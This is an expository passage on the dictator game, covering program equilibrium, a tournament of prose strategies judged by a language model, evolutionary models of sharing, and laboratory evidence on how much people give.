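*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids the endless loop with a program that occasionally cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates how the opponent would play against it and does the same. If the chance of cooperating outright is one in ten, a chain of these simulations has an average length of ten. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one before copies it, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat. Against an opponent that always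 takes, the program would share only one time in ten. The method is harder to use in larger groups because each program has to simulate more opponents. With three players it has to simulate two, and according to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the simulations can multiply.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a program that defects unless it can find a proof, below a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues had already shown that two copies of this program cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to need a proof that it will cooperate before it can do so.

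The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

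These methods choose the cooperative answer by design. If Oesterheld's program occasionally defected outright instead of cooperating, two instances of it would copy each other's defection.

Most programs are much harder to analyse than these. Glass recounts a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's code. The three most successful entries ignored their opponents' code and played randomly.

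### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

Glass used ordinary prose instead of code. The tournament already described paired each of nine short texts with every text, including itself. In each of the 81 pairings, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 decided how the text in the dictator's role would split a sum of 60.

Glass's payoff for an amount v is the natural logarithm of 1 + v, so the whole sum is worth 4.11 and half is worth 3.43. Sharing equally therefore lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43, which is 5.07 times the dictator's loss before rounding.

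The table gives the ranking and, in the last column, what the totals would have been if the payoff were simply the amount received.

| Strategy | When it shares | Shares given | Shares received | Score | Total amount received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 8 | 8 | 59.06 | 540 |
| Cooperation coalition | If the recipient is cooperative but not generous to selfish players | 3 | 7 | 59.01 | 660 |
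| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 5 | 7 | 57.65 | 600 |
| Conditional cooperator | If the recipient reciprocates | 7 | 7 | 56.30 | 540 |
| Anti-exploiter | If the recipient seems kind or cooperative | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | 510 |
| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with one another | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | 510 |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's decisions depend on the other player in a complex way | 7 | 6 | 52.86 | 510 |
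| Generous | Always | 9 | 5 | 48.08 | 420 |
| Selfish | Never | 0 | 1 | 40.43 | 570 |

Mirror and Cooperation coalition earn almost the same score in different ways. Mirror shares with every strategy except Selfish, and all of those strategies share with it. Cooperation coalition takes from four strategies that share with it. It and Chivalry take from each other, because Chivalry punishes it for taking from Generous. Cooperation coalition therefore gives five fewer shares than Mirror and receives one fewer. Losing that one share lowers its score slightly more than withholding the five raises it.

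With linear value, each share received makes up for only one share given, and Selfish rises from last place to third. Mirror gets 540, the same score every strategy would get if they all took everything. Cooperation coalition wins by taking from players who share with it, and they lose as much as it gains because the total is always 81 × 60.

Glass also modelled populations in which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. With linear value, Selfish and the top three strategies each made up a quarter of the population. Selfish fell to 9 per cent when half the sum was worth 51 per cent as much as the whole, and almost vanished when half was worth 55 per cent as much. With the logarithmic payoff and strong selection, about 80 per cent of random starting populations ended up divided equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator. The rest became mixtures that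 included Chivalry and Generous, and almost everyone shared in both cases.

The ranking depends on which strategies take part. Everyone always taking is still an equilibrium, even with logarithmic payoffs. Glass argues that an author who is unsure what others will submit should still avoid always taking, because Cooperation coalition weakly dominates it among these nine strategies. But no strategy is best against every possible text, since someone could always write a text that punishes that strategy specifically.

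To check the judge, Glass gave the same 81 decisions to two other language models. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge on 79 and Claude Fable 5 on 78. The disagreements were about borderline questions, such as whether Anti-exploiter is too generous to selfish players.

This agreement doesn't settle which answer is right when two Mirrors meet, because the text allows both sharing and taking. The judge chose sharing and cited tit-for-tat. Glass defends sharing as what someone who writes a reciprocal strategy most likely intends, but acknowledges that logic does not require it. If two Mirrors took from each other, Universalizability would also take from Mirror, and Mirror would take from it in return. With the other decisions unchanged, Mirror would score 53.5 and drop from first place to fifth.

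### When strategies can be misread or faked

In Glass's tournament, a player could not promise one thing and do another, because the judge applied the same text that others had read. People can hide their intentions, and readers can make mistakes. Suppose almost everyone shares only with those they believe to be conditional sharers. Let h be the chance that they recognise a real one, and f the chance that they mistake someone who always takes for one. If a share received is worth ρ (rho) times what a share given costs, being a conditional sharer pays better than always taking when

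f/h < 1 − 1/ρ.

In Glass's game, ρ is 5.07 and the limit is about 0.80, so if readers always recognise real sharers, sharing is worthwhile unless impostors succeed more than about 80 per cent of the time. With the square-root values and $100, ρ is about 2.4 and the limit is 0.59. With linear value the limit is zero, so any chance of fooling readers makes taking better than sharing.

Honest players also have a strong reason to make themselves easy to understand. In Glass's game, a player loses 3.43 by not being recognised as a sharer, but only 0.68 by mistakenly sharing with an impostor.

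Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. If a program learns nothing about its opponent, submitting it is no different from choosing an action in the original game, so a dictator does best by keeping everything.

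## Reputation, partner choice and group competition in simulated populations

Each player in an evolutionary model has a strategy, such as always sharing, and, unlike a payoff-maximising player, doesn't have to work out which choice earns the most. Strategies that earn more become more common because their users have more offspring or other players copy them.

Evolution of this kind doesn't favour sharing in the plain dictator game. Suppose players meet at random and toss a coin to decide who divides $10. Sharers and keepers do equally well as recipients, because dictators can't tell them apart. As dictators, keepers get $10 and sharers get $5, so keepers earn $2.50 more per game on average and eventually take over the population.

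### Recipients who can refuse a known miser

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of fairness behavior driven by reputation-based voluntary participation*, gave the players reputations. In a population of 50, random pairs play a dictator game in which the dictator either splits the sum evenly or leaves the recipient almost nothing. An observer then labels the dictator good or bad and tells everyone. Each player has one of four strategies, which specify whether to share with good recipients and whether to share with bad ones. From time to time a player compares payoffs with another and may copy that player's strategy, with a probability that rises with how much more the other earned.

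The observer judges the dictator by a social norm, whose verdict can depend on the dictator's choice, the dictator's previous label and the recipient's label. These have eight possible combinations, with two possible verdicts for each, which gives 256 norms. When everyone had to play, dictators chose an even split less than 34 per cent of the time under every norm.

Reputation alone does little to favor generosity because, as with threats in the repeated game, a miser loses only as much from being refused a share as they gained by keeping everything. Suppose almost everyone has a good label and shares only with recipients who have good labels. With $10 at stake, they get $5 in either role. A miser with a bad label gets $10 as dictator and nothing as recipient, which also averages $5.

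Zhang and colleagues then let recipients refuse to play with bad dictators, in which case both got nothing. If recipients refuse half the time, the miser's average as dictator falls to $5 and their overall average to $2.50. Under 16 of the norms, more than 55 per cent of divisions were now even. Dictators gain from sharing because refusals destroy money that a miser would otherwise have kept.

Under all 16 norms, a good dictator stays good by sharing with a good recipient and becomes bad by taking from one. Any dictator who takes from a bad recipient gets a good label, so players can punish misers without damaging their own reputations.

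Under the norms that Zhang and colleagues examined most closely, sharing became more common as recipients refused more often, up to a refusal rate of about 60 per cent. Beyond that, sharing declined. Dictators in the model occasionally fail to share by mistake and get a bad label. They can repair their reputation only by playing again, which is hard if almost everyone refuses.

A recipient loses very little by refusing a dictator who would have left almost nothing. But the researchers fixed the probability of refusal for everyone instead of letting it evolve, so the model doesn't explain why recipients refuse.

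In another version, good dictators could opt out of games with bad recipients for a small payment. Ten norms then produced even splits more than 55 per cent of the time. Under the four analysed in detail, sharing with a bad recipient earned the dictator a bad label, so almost everyone was labelled bad and shared with others labelled bad. A dictator who cared only about their own payoff would never opt out for a small payment, because they could play and keep the whole sum.

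### Recipients who can look for someone else

In 2011 Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard modelled a population in which one partner at each meeting is randomly chosen to propose the division, and anyone who refuses an offer meets someone else. Debove, Baumard and André (2015), in *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, explain that these rules give every recipient an alternative worth about half the sum.

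Suppose every proposer offers y dollars out of $10. A recipient who refuses has an equal chance of being proposer or recipient at the next meeting, and so expects

½(10 − y) + ½y = 5,

whatever y is. With a discount factor of γ between one meeting and the next, refusing is worth 5γ. A proposer therefore does best to offer 5γ, which is $4.50 at γ = 0.9 and $2.50 at γ = 0.5. The offer approaches half as changing partners becomes free. Natural selection can lead to the same offers without anyone calculating them, because recipients who accept too little lose money and those who demand too much waste time searching.

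The assumption that roles are random does much of the work here, and Debove and colleagues dropped it. In their model, half the population is strong and half is weak, and a strong individual always proposes when paired with a weak one. Let G be what a weak individual expects from a meeting. Half of these meetings are with another weak individual and yield $5 on average. The other half are with a strong individual, who offers just enough to prevent a refusal, or γG. So

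G = 2.5 + γG/2, which gives G = 5/(2 − γ).

The strong offer the weak $1.67 at γ = 0.5 and $4.09 at γ = 0.9. The offer again approaches $5 as γ approaches 1, because a weak individual can hold out for a partner who is no stronger.

Simulations showed the same pattern. Strong individuals offered close to half when finding a new partner was quick relative to how long partnerships lasted, even when only 5 per cent of the population was weak. They offered very little when the search was slow.

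However, some weak partners must exist. If recipients saw one offer at a time and only met people who always propose, refusing an offer would lead to another such meeting. G would then equal γG, which is possible only if G is zero. Being able to leave therefore doesn't help a permanent recipient if every other dictator is just as selfish.

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, use partner choice to explain the human sense of fairness. They argue that people evolved in an environment where they competed to be chosen for joint ventures that left every partner better off than working alone. People who offered less than others were left without partners, while those who offered more were exploited. A recipient in a one-shot dictator game contributes nothing and can't leave, so on this account any generosity there would have to come from a disposition that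 evolved for other interactions.

DeScioli (2013) objects that if outside options determine what people consider fair, fairness should follow supply and demand. Yet people often think prices in competitive markets are unfair.

### Dictators who want to stay ahead of their neighbours

In *Status maximization as a source of fairness in a networked dictator game* (Snellman, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018), simulated agents try to maximize status instead of money. They form a network, and in each cycle every linked pair plays twice, swapping roles. An agent's status rises when it gets richer and when its lead over a neighbour grows. Agents adjust how much they give by trial and error, continuing in the same direction if their status rises and reversing if it falls, so this is a model of learning rather than natural selection.

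Wanting to be ahead is itself a reason to keep the money. Suppose an agent with eight neighbours gives one of them a dollar. It has a dollar less, its lead over that neighbour shrinks by $2, and its lead over each of the other seven shrinks by $1. Its status falls by the sum of these losses, 10, whereas an agent that cared only about money would lose 1.

Agents give because they can lose partners. Each keeps a tally of how every other agent has affected its status, and cuts its link with any agent whose tally is negative. Each link brings in new money every cycle, averaging one full sum for each of the two agents. Every agent also pays a living cost. When this is 7.5 times the sum, an agent whose partners give as much as it does needs at least eight links to make a profit. The tallies fade at a set forgetting rate, which allows agents to restore broken links.

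With a living cost of 7.5 and a forgetting rate of 2, agents gave away 25 per cent on average, and about 12 per cent of them gave more than half. Both figures are close to those from real experiments, but Snellman and colleagues chose these settings because they produced this match. The full distribution fits less well, with peaks at gifts of about 15, 30 and 50 per cent and none at zero, whereas roughly 36 per cent of real dictators give nothing. Without forgetting, linked agents gave each other everything when there was no living cost and usually gave nothing when it was high.

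### Groups of sharers that reproduce faster

Sharing can also spread among players who know nothing about one another and can't refuse. In *Evolution of fairness in the dictator game by multilevel selection*, Smaldino, Schank and Miller (2015) simulated agents that played the dictator game for the resources they needed to reproduce. Offspring tended to stay near their parents, so sharers often lived among other sharers. Equal splits reduced differences in resources within a group, which helped the group as a whole to reproduce. Sharing evolved most easily in sparse populations, and only if resources were not too scarce relative to the agents' lifespans.

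An even split doesn't increase the total amount of food, so the surplus that Nowak's rules require has to come from another part of the model. In Schank's (2021) *A model of the evolution of equitable offers*, it comes from the timing of births. An agent can have offspring only after it has gathered enough food and a minimum time has passed since its own birth or its last offspring. In one version the minimum is 270 rounds, which corresponds to a human pregnancy if agents play once a day. On any day when an agent has gathered less than 90 per cent of the amount expected by then, its interval grows by 1 per cent of the minimum, or 2.7 days.

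Keeping everything makes such shortfalls common. In the two-player game without sharing, an agent's total food typically differs from the expected amount by about 32 per cent after 10 days and 6 per cent after 270. With even splits, the only variation left is the small random amount that Schank added to the sums. Sharers and keepers in separate groups gather the same amount on average, but sharers have fewer shortfalls and therefore shorter gaps between births.

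A keeper among sharers still does better than they do. In a group of ten with one keeper, the keeper gets 75 per cent of a sum per round on average and each sharer gets 47 per cent. But the keeper can't turn all this extra food into offspring, because it too must wait at least 270 days between births. The sharers gather food about 6 per cent more slowly than they would without the keeper, so they need about 286 days, even before any penalties for shortfalls. The minimum interval therefore makes the keeper's advantage in births much smaller than its advantage in food, so competition between groups can outweigh it more easily.

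Schank started with 10,000 agents who kept everything, in groups of ten that could split once they reached 20. One in a hundred offspring mutated to another strategy. More generous strategies spread in these groups but not in a population without groups. When shortfalls carried no penalty, generosity spread only if the minimum interval was very short, around 10 rounds. When groups could grow to 80 and more than 3 per cent of offspring moved away, generosity did not spread.

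The model also covers games with several dictators or several recipients. If k of the n players are dictators and each receives the same sum, everyone ends up with an equal amount when each dictator gives away a fraction

p = 1 − k/n.

The offer that would give everyone an equal share is a half with one dictator and one recipient, two thirds with one dictator and two recipients, and one third with two dictators and one recipient. Evolved offers broadly followed this order but fell short of equality. With two dictators and one recipient, the average offer was 19.5 per cent instead of 33. Schank attributes the gap to selection within each group, which favours keeping more and so opposes the selection between groups that favours equal shares.

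### Preferences that spread when like meets like

Evolution can also act on players' preferences. In this approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, players rationally maximise their own utility, but their preferences spread according to the material payoff those players earn.

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences would last if players couldn't see what others wanted but met someone who shared their preferences more often than chance would predict. The parameter σ (sigma) measures this tendency. It is 0 when players meet at random, and 1/2 between siblings if each child takes its values from either parent with equal probability.

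Suppose everyone plays strategy x and a few newcomers play y. Let π(y, x) be the payoff from playing y against x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and an established player otherwise, so newcomers earn

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y)

on average. If established players already choose the strategy that maximises this expression, no newcomer can do better. Such players act as if they partly wanted the highest payoff for themselves and partly asked what would happen if both players did as they do. Alger and Weibull call anyone with such preferences *Homo moralis* and write κ (kappa) for the weight on the second question. Their main result is that evolution favours κ = σ.

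They apply this to a dictator game in which either player is equally likely to be the dictator. Suppose the sum is $10, the recipient starts with nothing and v(x) is the value of x dollars. A dictator who gives g then maximises

v(10 − g) + κv(g).

The second term is what the player would receive as recipient if the other player gave the same amount. If value is logarithmic, the best gift g satisfies 1/(10 − g) = κ/g, so the dictator keeps a fraction 1/(1 + κ) of the sum. If value is linear, each dollar given costs 1 and adds κ, so a dictator with κ below 1 keeps everything.

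| Weight κ | Amount kept, logarithmic value | Amount kept, square-root value | Amount kept, linear value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10 |
| 0.2 | $8.33 | $9.62 | $10 |
| 0.5 | $6.67 | $8.00 | $10 |
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | Any amount is equally good |

Sharing creates a surplus because an extra unit is worth more to someone who has less, as in insurance between farmers. Sharers tend to meet other sharers, so enough of that surplus goes to them to make sharing optimal. The argument would fail if one player were always the dictator, because the recipient would never get a turn to divide the money.

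The tendency can exist without kinship. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with classes of 100, where new teaching changes the ethics of 40 students in one class on average and half of all graduates form partnerships with classmates. In that case σ is about 0.2. The model implies that people would give nothing to outsiders if they could also see which group a stranger belonged to.

A later paper, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and repairs it. It also shows that the result fails if players can randomise in equilibrium or coordinate on playing different strategies. When randomising is possible, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism, which puts a fixed weight on the other player's payoff. The dispute makes little difference to the dictator's gift, because an altruist whose weight is κ also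 maximises v(10 − g) + κv(g).

### Whether the models assume what they set out to explain

Sharing evolves in these models because their rules make it advantageous, and in some cases it is fair to object that the conclusion was built in. Zhang and colleagues gave recipients a fixed tendency to refuse, and Snellman and colleagues chose settings that produced realistic gifts.

But the rules did not guarantee the results. Even splits did not rise above 55 per cent under 240 of the 256 norms, although recipients could refuse, and too much refusal made sharing less common, which few people would have guessed. Schank's agents stayed selfish when he removed the groups. Debove and colleagues dropped the most convenient assumption of the earlier partner-choice model, and strong individuals still offered the weak almost half when they lost little by changing partners.

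O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, argues that models are useful partly because they can refute evolutionary stories that sound plausible. Her example is John Maynard Smith's 1964 work, which was central to refuting an earlier account of how altruism evolves through group selection. She also warns that such models explain behaviour, not the psychology behind it. An agent in Schank's model might give 40 per cent because it dislikes inequality, follows a norm or acts from habit, and it would have the same number of offspring in each case. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about real people.

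Whether dislike of inequality spreads can also depend on what players know about each other and how they learn. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, describes a model by Kim and Lee in which it spreads if bargainers know each other's preferences, but not reliably if they are uncertain. Torsell instead had players learn from repeated bargaining with the same partner, and those who disliked inequality took over. In Torsell's game, both players demand a share and get nothing if the demands add up to more than the total. Players who disliked inequality did better because of how quickly pairs learned to make compatible demands and which demands they settled on. They would not have this advantage in a dictator game, because the recipient makes no demand.

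## What people give in the laboratory, and how the game serves as a baseline

Experimenters use the dictator game as a baseline in two ways. Someone who maximises only their own payoff gives nothing, so experimenters can compare real gifts with zero. They can also subtract dictator-game gifts from the transfers people make in a game where the recipient can refuse or repay. The difference should then be due to the recipient's ability to respond.

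### Gifts compared with zero

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined 616 treatments, or versions of an experiment, from more than a hundred experiments published over 25 years. Dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the sum on average. About 36 per cent of them gave nothing, and giving exactly half was another common choice. Those who did give must therefore have given roughly 44 per cent on average, so the overall average of 28 per cent poorly describes what a typical dictator does.

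Many people clearly don't maximise their own money in this setting. As with the Cornell students, this is evidence about what people want, not evidence against the proof. Cox (2000), in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity*, complains that researchers often treat unselfish behaviour as evidence against game theory.

We also can't tell from the gifts why people give. A dictator who dislikes inequality and one who wants to look fair may both hand over $5. A careless choice can also look generous, because a dictator can't give less than zero. Someone who picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would give $5 of $10 on average. But if everybody else kept everything, more than half of all dictators would have to choose at random to raise the average to 28 per cent, and their choices wouldn't produce a peak at half.

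Engel tried two statistical models that treat gifts of zero differently. A Tobit model assumes that some dictators who gave nothing would have taken money from the recipient if they could. A hurdle model treats whether to give and how much to give as separate decisions, so a change in the experiment could lead more people to give without raising the average gift among those who give.

### Subtracting dictator gifts from ultimatum offers

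When Forsythe and colleagues compared the dictator and ultimatum games with real money, dictators gave considerably less than proposers offered. The difference measures how much the recipient's right to refuse adds to an offer.

Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, put the average ultimatum offer in industrialised societies at 40 to 50 per cent. Subtracting Engel's 28 per cent leaves 12 to 22 percentage points that might be due to the risk of refusal. This is a rough estimate, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments. It also doesn't show how many proposers worried about refusal, because someone who worried but would have given half anyway had no need to offer more.

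The comparison depends on paying the players. Forsythe and colleagues replicated their results for both games when they paid players, but the ultimatum results did not replicate without pay. The difference between the unpaid games would therefore have depended on which sessions they used.

### Cox's three games

James Cox applied the same method to the trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe had introduced in 1995. Two players start with $10 each. The first can send any whole number of dollars, s, and the experimenter triples it. The second can then return any amount, r, of the tripled money. The first player ends up with 10 − s + r and the second with 10 + 3s − r.

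A second player who cares only about their own payoff returns nothing. A first player who expects this, and who also cares only about their own payoff, sends nothing, so the pair finish with a total of $20 instead of a possible $40. In the original experiment, first players sent $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back.

The first player might have sent money without expecting any back, so the first amount doesn't necessarily measure trust. Nor does the second amount necessarily measure reciprocity, since the second player might have shared a windfall with anyone who had less. Cox added two dictator games to measure these motives separately.

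| Game | First player | Second player | What a transfer can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trust game | Chooses how much to send | Chooses how much to return | Trust or generosity from the first player, reciprocity or generosity from the second |
| B: first dictator game | Chooses how much to send | Has no choice | Generosity from the first player |
| C: second dictator game | Has no choice | Chooses how much to return | Generosity from the second player |

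Game B is the tripling game described earlier, in which the average gift was $3.60. In game A, according to EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, six of 32 first players sent nothing, seven sent $5 and 13 sent all $10. With the few other amounts included, the average must have been about $6. People would have sent $3.60 of this with no hope of repayment, so trust accounts for the remaining $2.40 or so.

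In game C, Cox gave each pair the amounts that a pair in game A had after the first player's choice, without telling them where the amounts came from. If a first player in game A had sent $5, the first player in the matching pair in game C started with $5 and the second with $25. A second player who wanted equal payoffs would hand over $10 in either game, so a return of $10 in game A would not show that this player was repaying a kindness.

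In game C, 13 of the 32 second players gave money to someone who had done nothing for them. Six of the 32 had no extra money to give, because six first players in game A had sent nothing, so half of those who could give something did. Second players returned significantly more in game A, and Cox concluded that they were also reciprocating there.

Later experiments support the first of these subtractions better than the second. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017) repeated the three games with online workers and again found trust among first players, but not reciprocity among second players. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among Americans recruited through Prolific, another online platform. Second players did not return significantly less when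 the money had reached them automatically. Money returned in an ordinary trust game is therefore weak evidence of reciprocity unless the experimenter also runs something like game C, although these results don't prove that nobody reciprocated.

The subtraction also assumes that people are equally generous in both games, which may be false. A first player who would send all $10 in game B can't send more in game A, however trusting they are. Another may be less generous in game A because the second player can return some of the money. As *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) notes, Cox compared different groups of people, so the $2.40 is a difference between group averages and doesn't show how much any one person trusted their partner.

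### Three procedures under one name

A baseline should mean the same thing in every experiment, but economists have run the dictator game in at least three ways. In the standard procedure, half the participants are dictators and the rest only receive. In the interactive procedure, which Andreoni and Miller introduced, everyone gives to one person and receives from another, and ends up with what they didn't give away plus what they received. Under role uncertainty, everyone writes down a division, and a random draw determines whose division counts.

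Engel's analysis did not distinguish between these procedures. Grech, Nax and Soos therefore read the instructions in all 131 papers and recorded which procedure each treatment used.

An own-payoff maximiser keeps everything under all three, because nobody's choice affects what they receive from someone else. People with other goals may behave differently. Suppose everyone starts with $10 and each dollar given is worth m dollars to the recipient. In the standard game, a dictator who wants equal payoffs gives 10/(1 + m), which is $5 when m is 1 and $3.33 when m is 2. In the interactive game, if everyone gives g, each person ends up with

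10 + (m − 1)g.

Payoffs are then equal whatever g is. When m is 2, everyone doubles their money if they all give everything, but when m is below 1, giving makes everyone poorer. In theory, even moderately altruistic players should switch from giving nothing to giving everything once m is high enough.

The experiments show a weaker version of this pattern. Grech and colleagues estimate that the interactive procedure changes the average gift by −13.8 + 8.3m percentage points compared with the standard one. Gifts are therefore about 5.5 points lower when m is 1, as in an ordinary game, and about 2.8 points higher when m is 2. Role uncertainty lowers gifts by about 5 points, though this estimate is only marginally significant. In theory, role uncertainty should not change the choices of either own-payoff maximisers or altruists.

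These estimates compare experiments that differed in many other ways, and relatively few used the two less common procedures. Experiments designed to test the difference have had mixed results. Grech and Nax found that an online sample gave more under the interactive procedure, but in later experiments other American samples tended to give less under it. In a representative sample, women were more generous in the interactive game and men in the standard one. Whether one group appears more generous than another may therefore depend on the procedure, especially if the researchers used a different one for each group.

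Grech and colleagues also found many errors in Engel's data. Of the 445 treatments in the main regression, 286 had the wrong standard error and 10 had the wrong average gift. The most common mistake was to enter a standard deviation, which measures how much gifts vary from person to person, as a standard error, which measures how precisely an experiment estimates the average. With 100 dictators, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so the mistake gave a fairly precise experiment far too little weight. Most of Engel's conclusions still held after the corrections.

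Le Zhang and Andreas Ortmann had already reanalysed Engel's study in 2014. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online record of replications, reports that they found it robust except for how Engel coded experiments in which dictators could take money as well as give it. Engel found that the option to take had no significant effect on giving, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it reduced giving. In the regressions by Grech and colleagues, correcting the data changed the estimated effect from 6.7 points more giving to 6.0 points less, although neither estimate was statistically significant.

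The average also depends on who takes part. After the corrections, students gave about 12 percentage points less than non-students under otherwise equal conditions. A baseline from a university laboratory may therefore be too low for the general population.

### Real, unlikely and imaginary money

People might give more when generosity costs them nothing. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, tested this with 1,195 British participants on Prolific, who divided £1 under role uncertainty. The researchers randomly assigned them to be paid for certain, to be paid with a one in ten chance, or to make a hypothetical choice.

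The average gift was about 42 per cent in all three groups. More than 60 per cent of participants gave exactly half, and only about 10 per cent gave nothing. The researchers had expected hypothetical choices to be more erratic, but they clustered more tightly around an even split. Fewer people gave everything away when the money was imaginary, but the proportion who gave nothing did not change significantly.

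Real payment mattered when the researchers raised the sum to £5 in a second experiment with 308 people.

| Payment for dividing £5 | Average gift | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | £1.57 | 31.4% |
| One chance in ten | £2.12 | 42.4% |
| Hypothetical | £2.05 | 41.1% |

A one in ten chance of payment had the same effect as no payment. This is a problem for models in which dictators care only about the final amounts and weigh them by their probability. A one in ten chance reduces the value of every division by the same proportion, so it shouldn't change which division is best. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that an expected 50p was too little for people to take seriously. The Cornell students faced similar odds, which is another reason to distrust their high rate of even splits.

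The £1 and £5 experiments are harder to compare with each other. They took place four years apart, the average age was 32 in the first and 45 in the second, and only the first group had completed other tasks beforehand. But unpaid participants gave similar shares in both years, which suggests that the larger sum caused the change among those who were paid.

Some participants may not have believed that the money was imaginary. In a third experiment, the researchers gave 299 people one of three descriptions of an unpaid £5 game and asked how likely they thought it was that somebody would receive real money. When the instructions called the payments "hypothetical", the average answer was 30 per cent, and fewer than 30 per cent of participants were sure that nobody would be paid. The average was 40 per cent when the instructions asked people to imagine the situation, and about 10 per cent when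 the instructions stated that the money was not real.

People gave £2.03 on average when told that the money was not real and £1.64 when told that it was hypothetical, a significant difference. Brañas-Garza and colleagues argue that people's beliefs about payment explain how much they give. But only 18 participants were certain they would be paid, and although they gave less than the others, the difference was not statistically significant.

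Participants who were told that payment was hypothetical gave £2.05 in the second experiment but £1.64 in the third. That gap is almost as large as the one between hypothetical and certain payment in the second experiment. One possible reason is that people in the third experiment had to think about whether the money was real just before they chose. Small changes in an unpaid game may therefore shift the baseline almost as much as paying people does.

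### Larger sums

If people give because the sums are trivial, gifts should shrink as the stakes grow. Forsythe and colleagues found no effect when they doubled the sum from $5 to $10, but with only 69 dictators they could have missed a moderate effect.

Larney and colleagues combined experiments that had varied the amount of money at stake, excluding those that used hypothetical or earned money. They measured the effect of higher stakes as the fall in the average share offered, divided by the standard deviation of the offers. Across 18 comparisons from dictator games, the effect was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). If the standard deviation is 25 per cent of the sum, this means the average gift falls by 3.5 percentage points.

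In 13 comparisons from ultimatum games, the effect was only 0.02 and not significant. A proposer with more money at stake also loses more if the offer is refused, which could cancel out any greater temptation to be selfish. This explanation is tentative because the difference between the two games was not statistically significant.

Most of the dictator experiments tested modest increases in the stakes. In the median study, the larger sum was 4.5 times the smaller one, and the median larger sum was $20. Larney and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase would have an effect of about 0.20 and a hundredfold increase about 0.44. Assuming the same standard deviation, a hundredfold increase would lower the average gift by about 11 percentage points, leaving it still well above zero.

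The estimate for very large sums is uncertain because it relies heavily on one experiment in Bangladesh, where the sum was about either one or a hundred days' wages. Among 45 people who played the usual giving version, the effect of the larger sum was 1.10, by far the biggest in the dictator games. Among another 45, whose instructions described the same kind of choice in terms of taking rather than giving, the effect was −0.10, so the larger sum made no detectable difference.

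## What happens to giving when observers, windfalls and obligation are removed

Larger sums reduce laboratory gifts only slightly, so experimenters have looked for other features of the game that might make people give. They have hidden the dictator's choice from the experimenter, made players earn the money, let dictators take as well as give, and let them avoid the decision. Secrecy brings the game closer to the proof's assumptions, because it makes later consequences less likely. The other changes don't affect the proof, because an own-payoff maximiser keeps everything whoever earned it, and takes more if the rules allow.

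### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

In most dictator games, the recipient doesn't know who the dictator is, but the experimenter does. In *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games* (1991), Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues suspected that this affected giving. Dictators might fear that they wouldn't be invited to later paid experiments if they made a greedy choice, in which case giving could be selfish. Or they might just not want the experimenter to think they're greedy.

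The researchers designed a double-blind procedure in which only the dictator could know what they had done. Fourteen people in one room each received a plain envelope from a fellow participant who acted as monitor. Twelve envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper; the other two held 20 blank slips. Each person opened their envelope inside a large cardboard box and removed ten items in any combination, so every envelope felt equally thick. Recipients in another room then picked envelopes. A recipient who found only paper couldn't tell whether the dictator had kept the money or never had any.

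Of the 36 dictators who had money to divide, two thirds gave nothing and 84 per cent gave no more than $1. Two gave $5 and one gave $9. When Forsythe and colleagues ran a $10 game without this secrecy, 79 per cent of dictators gave something. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people give mostly because of what they expect others to do or think, not because they privately prefer equal shares.

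However, the two experiments differed in more than secrecy. The double-blind dictators handled cash, received a larger fee for attending, and followed a procedure that may have led them to think keeping the money was acceptable. In 1996, Hoffman, McCabe and Smith relaxed the precautions in stages. First they dropped the monitor and the envelopes without money, then they let the experimenters see how much each dictator had left, and finally they had dictators write their choice on a form and collect their pay from the experimenter. According to EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games*, gifts tended to rise as secrecy weakened, but most of the differences between versions were not significant.

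Bolton and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy directly at Penn State University and found none. In their ordinary version, the monitor paid each dictator and so knew what they had chosen, and about 56 per cent of dictators gave nothing. In the secret version, dictators put the recipient's money into identical unmarked boxes, dropped these in a common bin and left without reporting their choice. They gave slightly more than dictators in the ordinary version.

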